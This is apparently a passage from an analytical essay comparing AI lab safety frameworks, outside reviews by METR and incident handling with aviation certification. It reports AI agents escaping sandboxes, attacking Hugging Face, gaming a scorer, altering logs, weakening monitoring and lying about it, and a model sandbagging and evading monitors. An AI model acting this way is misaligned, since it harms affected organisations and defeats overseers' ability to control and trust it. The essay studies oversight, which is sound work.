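| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
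| Automating research in key fields, AI above all | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and better attack testing | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself for the first and third thresholds, but does not guarantee this. It makes no such forecast for the other two, where the recommendation will probably require security at roughly the level the RAND Corporation calls SL4. That level is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is therefore wider for the more capable models.

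Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a post published with the new version. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

Critics saw the change to the policy as a broken promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange from October between Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained, among other things, that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it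 stays at the frontier, and pointed to measures that had cost it money, including its strict biological safeguards.

Calvin is right that the promise has gone. It was never absolute, because Version 2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. But Version 3.0 removed the promise before any such emergency arose. Anthropic still has a serious reason, since a pause by one lab might achieve little. Certification deals with this problem by applying the same requirement to every manufacturer, so that none can gain by skipping it. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide which labs must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are adequate.

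### What Version 3 requires

Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress on these goals and does not treat them as hard commitments. It may change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. In April 2026 it reported achieving two of the goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects.

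Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. System cards come out with new models, but a Risk Report covers all public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic must estimate the residual risk for each threat, explain whether the benefits justify it, and report where its practice departed from what it had described earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's headings for the August 2026 report include unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

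The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. They need the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other labs' models would be dangerous anyway. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its members hold no stake in the company.

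The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a measurable limit for a general-purpose model. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means squaring a year's gain, because progress multiplies. If labs normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, they gain a factor of 9. At double the rate, they would gain a factor of 9², or 81.

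In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic decided that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, a chip shortage might have halved the rate of progress had AI systems doing research not made up the difference. AI would then have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but the overall pace would look normal. Anthropic's reason was that a steady trend makes runaway acceleration less likely to follow. That may be right, but the company's models could then do a large part of its research without crossing the threshold.

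### The competitor clauses

Anthropic has kept some commitments to delay, which depend on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment until it can do so, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their protection and will delay until it does. Under a third clause, if a rival introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may keep releasing models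 in the meantime.

These conditions will rarely hold. Labs keep their strongest models secret for a time, so Anthropic can seldom be sure that no rival is close behind. The second clause requires good evidence about every relevant competitor, and a single secretive or careless lab is enough to stop it from applying. Neither clause requires a delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which some labs have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this leaves the decision to its leaders.

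### When an outsider must review the evidence

The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. A report is significantly redacted if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Its chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted.

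Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report, even if the two conditions do not hold. Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the Trust regularly. This is a real check, because the Trust's members do not profit from a release. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and a request for a review does not stop Anthropic from deploying a model.

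Reviewers under this procedure must have no financial interests in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Like TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, it does not assess whether the product is safe.

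### What the August 2026 report claimed

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. The Next Web reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The second report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2.

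Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

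Anthropic gives four arguments that its new models are unlikely to have hidden misalignment. It had not found any in earlier models, and experiments with training designed to produce it gave some reassurance. The company also examined the new models' training and tested their behaviour. Anthropic considers hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one argument, but "very unlikely" based on all four.

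Combining the arguments adds less if they could fail together. Two independent arguments that each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of ten would together cut them by a factor of 100. But if a model that recognises tests could fool both, the combined reduction may be close to a factor of ten. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, noting that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

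### METR's review of October 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its review of this part of the report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

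The policy allows for such an argument. Anthropic expects the case that a model will not commit sabotage to rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities at first, and to need more evidence as models improve. But Anthropic cannot rely on those limits for a much more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If those methods would probably have produced a "low" rating even when the risk was higher, the rating is little evidence of the actual risk. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than the methods Anthropic used to reach it.

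The reviewers based their assessment entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their work as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for having an outsider read the full text.

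Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR made small changes to the wording and method and kept its conclusions the same.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR's first review for Anthropic, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's Sam Bowman adds in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR could ask many parts of the company for information. METR disagreed on some details but accepted that the risk was very low. In March 2026, it reached the same overall view of Claude Opus 4.6, using nonpublic evidence and its own measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete, which it had gathered for other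 purposes (METR, 2026).

The review published in May 2026 was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February report, partly from a survey of people who used its models, that the risk of a catastrophe from the models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Sample size matters because even if 20 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not do their job, up to about 14 percent of all staff could still think that it could, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule.

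METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review covering them.

An aviation authority in this position would normally tell the applicant to come back with better evidence. Here the reviewer found the missing evidence elsewhere, and the model had already been in use for about three months.

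### Review without a veto

On 15 October 2026, five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It wanted outsiders to see that information and report their conclusions.

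*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a six-person team that has company equipment and workspace. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes, but it can still require them to remove sensitive information.

Closer access for outsiders can help even if nothing is published, because a company preparing material for them can discover things it has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set that its search for test incidents had overlooked. Those transcripts led it to a fourth case of a model breaking into a real system.

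The first results of the high-access work came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The policy leaves that finding to Anthropic, so METR's opinion does not trigger the duties attached to highly capable models.

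A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the study, Anthropic did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

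Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to automate research might speed up the race it warns about in its policy. The FAA also keeps manufacturers' trade secrets confidential. But the FAA's decision takes effect whether or not the public sees the evidence, while METR can influence events only by persuading people, and redactions make that harder.

### How far METR resembles a certification authority

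Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for a government and can have people prosecuted, whereas METR stays at Anthropic's discretion. Gyges also notes that METR has only about 35 employees, by its own account has staff with strong social ties to people at AI companies, and works from a research centre that houses some of them.

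The differences from an aviation authority are clear on five points:

| | METR at Anthropic | FAA or EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval for formal reviews under the policy | The law, and an applicant cannot choose a different authority at home |
| Who pays | Its donors, since it takes no cash from labs, though it accepts free use of their models | Public funds and, at EASA, fees fixed by regulation |
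| What it may see | Whatever the agreement allows | The evidence needed to show compliance, without which there is no certificate |
| What standard it applies | Its own judgement of whether the evidence supports the company's risk rating | Published requirements, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure |
| Whether it can refuse | No, but it can publish its disagreement | Yes |

METR's financial ties to Anthropic are probably not the most serious weakness of the outside review. Gyges argues that METR's free use of the models is worth millions of dollars and that some of its funding can be traced back to investors in Anthropic. But EASA also depends partly on fees from the companies it assesses, although Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, whereas those companies cannot stop paying EASA because they dislike a decision. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic, as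 the May and October reviews show.

Access has improved the most. METR worked from a single document in October and from extensive internal data in November. Its staff may now see more of a frontier lab's daily work than an inspector usually sees of an aircraft maker's, especially where the aviation authority delegates checks to the maker, as it did with the 737 MAX. But an authority's access is more secure because that access does not depend on the company's goodwill.

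The missing standard is harder to replace. When METR agrees that a risk is low, it does not confirm that the risk is below a set limit, because no one has set one. The policy's test for the whole industry is a "strong argument". Reviewers can judge whether an argument is strong, but they may disagree, and Anthropic can decide that the benefits justify the risk regardless.

METR's review also comes too late to serve as approval. The October review covered models as of 15 July and appeared 97 days later, when Claude Mythos 5 had long been in use. Even under the formal procedure, reviewers may receive a report up to a week after the board and the Trust. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before those bodies consider the report. If it succeeds, the board would have the reviewers' opinion when it considered the report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling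 Officer could still release a model that METR considered unsafe.

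## Test incidents of 2026 and OpenAI's pause in training

Labs use their safety frameworks mainly to decide whether to release a model. In the summer of 2026, several labs discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability, before any release decision. In the most serious case, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A few weeks later, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might have reached the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework. The company had not yet decided what safeguards a model at that level would need.

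### The High and Critical thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year, deals with severe harm. OpenAI defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people when connected to equipment |
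| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

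A model rated High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

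OpenAI described the safeguards it would want at High but none for Critical. It would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for Critical, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. A critique from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted this gap and also found the High standard vague, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI gave no measure of what is sufficient. The critique also asked for incident reporting. OpenAI partly answered that request in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal compliance document with sections on investigating incidents and reporting them externally.

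OpenAI came close to predicting what happened that summer when it warned in its Preparedness Framework that a model able to get around sandboxes, the isolated computers in which labs run untrusted code, could weaken the company's control over every other risk. But at the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI required safeguards against a misaligned model only for large-scale internal deployment, and it was unclear whether a test counted. OpenAI also wanted testers to use versions of a model that almost never refuse, since refusals would hide its full abilities. The testers were therefore using some of the company's most capable models in their least restrained form.

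### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training new research models as agents, which work through a task step by step using software tools. On many tasks, each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May one agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned the service into a message board, and by 26 May one had reached the internet.

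An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders of that response did not know what the first team had seen in May. Tests resumed, and on 8 July the agents built a new message board and got back online.

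The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with a hard task and a very large allowance for reasoning rarely gave up. They began searching for anything useful on outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

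Between 10 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some refused to take part. One stopped after noting in its reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to the agents, which had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems that day. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, nine days after they first ran code there, and announced the connection on 21 July.

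### How complete OpenAI's account was

OpenAI admitted its role within about a day of discovering it and published a 37-page technical report 36 days later. It also let outsiders examine the agents' records. No one forced it to act so quickly, and the report includes facts that embarrass the company.

OpenAI's first account was wrong about why the agents attacked. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that they had broken in to get solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept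 their answers, and hiding the test solutions better would not have removed that motive. They also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. Neither the break-in nor the attempts to alter the logs gained them anything, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the code.

The August report disclosed the missed warnings of May and June. OpenAI also found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings and sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI monitored the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, in much of its other work but not in these tests. It says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them during the investigation using what it had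 learned from the incident.

Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI limited their study to 7 to 13 July, which left out both early warnings and most of the intrusion into the company's own systems. It could also redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the investigation. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they marked in the report. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did that week, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff failed to stop them. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

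### Astra and the pause

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI treated uncertainty about whether a model had reached a threshold as a reason for stronger protection.

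OpenAI had already stopped some work because of the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the pauses on 18 August, and a post on 1 September gave an update. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL).

| Work | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Resumed case by case under new controls |
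| RL on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | For two weeks after the incident | Continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | Many jobs still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned RL run | On hold by 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | After the incident | Still on hold on 1 September |

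Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. The pause cost the company money and delayed its work in a close race, and it shows that a lab can stop training while its competitors continue, at least for a few weeks.

The pause was still less than the framework called for. OpenAI had written that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for Critical, but it halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. Those controls were arguably the missing safeguards, in which case the condition for a halt lapsed as OpenAI put them in place. But OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical that anyone could check them against. An aircraft maker would have to agree on the requirements with the authority before showing that it met them.

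Whether OpenAI can run its own framework is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The new version does not seem to have appeared, since none of the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page is a new framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. Models now train without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表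 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These are improvements on July, when the agents were online for days before anyone stopped them. But OpenAI can change its practices more easily than a published framework, and it released its first Critical model under a framework that assumed it had no such models.

### The evidence behind Astra's release

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and used them to take control. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical.

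By then OpenAI had encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the computers on which it ran and begun monitoring all its use of tools. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should stop the activity. This reverses the practice of June, when the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

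OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. OpenAI therefore also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts for signs of abuse.

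In another test, engineers recreated the July situation by planting bait in the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. By the 3/n rule, even 300 runs without a failure would not rule out a true failure rate of 1 percent, and that limit would apply only to situations like those in the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also clarified how the bait test related to the model's training.

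OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most worryingly, when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI saw this mostly when it had instructed the model to hide, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than its predecessor. However, Astra's ability to hide misbehavior makes its good record in monitored tests weaker evidence that it follows the rules.

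### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

After OpenAI's announcement, other labs looked for similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

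Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not blame the set-up alone, although the models were doing what the test asked in what they had been told was a simulation. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which makes them less alarming than the Hugging Face attack, but the late discovery of the fourth case shows that Anthropic's first search was incomplete.

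Meta blamed an outside testing company's misconfiguration for a similar break-in by a model it was developing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Google has confirmed break-ins by Gemini as well. The labs' tests all relied on environments that were supposed to be isolated but were not. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had begun disclosing its own incidents by then, and METR's October review cast doubt on its monitoring.

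OpenAI continued to publish cases, and by 16 October it had described 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one case from June, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, the magazine Information Age reported. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

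The gap of about three months means that OpenAI was slow either to detect the breach or to tell the government. Either way, the portal's operators lost time in which they could have checked their systems. Hugging Face, by contrast, found its intruder itself. On 28 July OpenAI had said that it had identified nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack and that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services. That may have been accurate at the time, but outsiders could not check it.

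On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two more recent cases, ABC News reported, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The new monitoring had therefore not solved the problem, though OpenAI might never have learned of such cases without it.

### Who investigates an accident

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international rules for investigating aviation accidents and serious incidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it, through a body independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the accident. In the United States, that body is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the Waymo school-bus case.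 A manufacturer's engineers may help, but the manufacturer does not choose the period under study or write the conclusions.

METR and Redwood's work for OpenAI is the closest equivalent to an NTSB investigation. Like the NTSB, they could not force anyone to act on their findings, but the NTSB has a legal right to evidence and controls the scope of its work. With those powers, METR and Redwood could have traced events back to the warning of late May and asked the staff on duty on 27 June why they let the test continue. METR has since proposed that independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

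OpenAI's logs contained the agents' written reasoning at each step, which in one respect gave investigators better evidence than aviation investigators usually have. A flight recorder stores measurements and sound. But the agents tried to change their logs, which pilots cannot do with a flight data recorder. If models also learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, as Astra can to some extent, the logs will become less useful.

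Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. American law supports this by barring NTSB reports from lawsuits for damages. People are more willing to explain a mistake if their explanation will not become evidence against them. OpenAI took a similar approach in its August report, which discussed training, impossible tasks, missing monitors and poor communication between teams, but did not single out employees.

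OpenAI has no such legal protection. In the week of the report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states told it to preserve documents. Those inquiries are legitimate, since a company should answer for damage to others. Aviation has lawsuits and prosecutions too, but keeps them separate from the safety investigation. OpenAI has only its own report for both purposes, so each frank admission in it could also help a prosecutor, which gives the company a reason to leave things out of the next one.

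### Near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise someone for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. The reports go to NASA because pilots would be less open with the FAA, which can take away their licences.

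The agent that reached the internet on 26 May had done no known damage, which made the incident a useful near miss, but the warning did not pass from one OpenAI team to another. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations, but the team in May had no clear rule on whom to inform. The company says it has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a problem and who can stop a run.

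The labs' published cases partly serve as a reporting system, because other developers can learn from them. METR has also collected 44 incidents involving agents from the major developers. But the companies choose what to publish, usually after an investigation, and workers who see something odd have no outside body to tell in confidence, as aviation workers have with NASA. Legal duties to report don't fill the gap, since European rules may not cover the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Nobody publishes how many tests the labs run in total, so it is unclear whether the 44 incidents mean that agents misbehave often or that a few organisations looked hard.

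### Fixing the whole fleet

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive. No one may then fly an affected aircraft without making the required inspection or repair. The directive applies to every operator, including those that have had no trouble.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model, reported the software flaws to their maker and rebuilt its test environments. Anthropic searched its own test records and found incidents. That search resembled the inspection that a directive would have required, but no authority ordered every developer to check that its test environments were sealed. Each lab decided for itself whether to look, how far back to go and whether to stop testing in the meantime.

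A mandatory fix also has to address the right cause. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. The directive left the software unchanged, and the second crash followed four months later. OpenAI made a similar mistake on a smaller scale in early July, when it closed the route it knew about and restarted its tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

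Aviation also regulates tests. An American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it can fly an unproven design, and the test flights must take place over open water or thinly populated areas. The FAA accepts that a prototype may crash and tries to protect people on the ground. OpenAI needed no such permission to run a model with reduced safeguards and instructions to attack software, on a network that turned out not to be fully isolated.

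After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until the agency had approved new software and pilot training. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, less than six weeks after it discovered the attack. The company itself set the conditions for the restart and judged that it had met them.

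## Safety cases: from nuclear plants and aircraft to frontier models

When OpenAI restarted its training runs, it described its new controls but did not publish a complete argument that they were enough. In several certified industries, a company has to write such an argument, called a safety case, and a regulator checks it. Frontier labs have borrowed this practice more openly than any other practice from those industries. Google DeepMind requires safety cases for its most dangerous models, and Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble them. Waymo's safety case covers one taxi service in known cities, but labs have a harder task because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

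### Origins and purpose

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). At the time, most dangerous industries relied on detailed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because companies could follow every rule without asking what else might go wrong (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and in 1992 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in Britain.

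The reviewer of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues recommend the method for frontier AI partly because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would make a model safe. The drawback is that reviewers must judge every argument afresh and may accept a bad one. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

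Engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. Starting early lets the argument influence the design. If engineers writing the safety case for an altitude-hold system realise that ice could block both sensors, the designers can move one before anyone builds the aircraft. Later, a fault in service may disprove one of the safety case's claims, and the engineers then have to correct the argument or modify the aircraft.

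### Goals, strategies, context and evidence

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. Its main elements might look like this for altitude hold:

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim the author must support | Altitude hold will not put the aircraft into a dive |
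| Strategy | The reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones | Deal with each hazard on the list in turn |
| Context | The setting in which the claim applies | One type of aircraft, flown by trained pilots |
| Assumption | Something the author takes as true | The hazard list is complete |
| Solution | The evidence for a goal | Tests in which commands stayed within five degrees of nose-down pitch |

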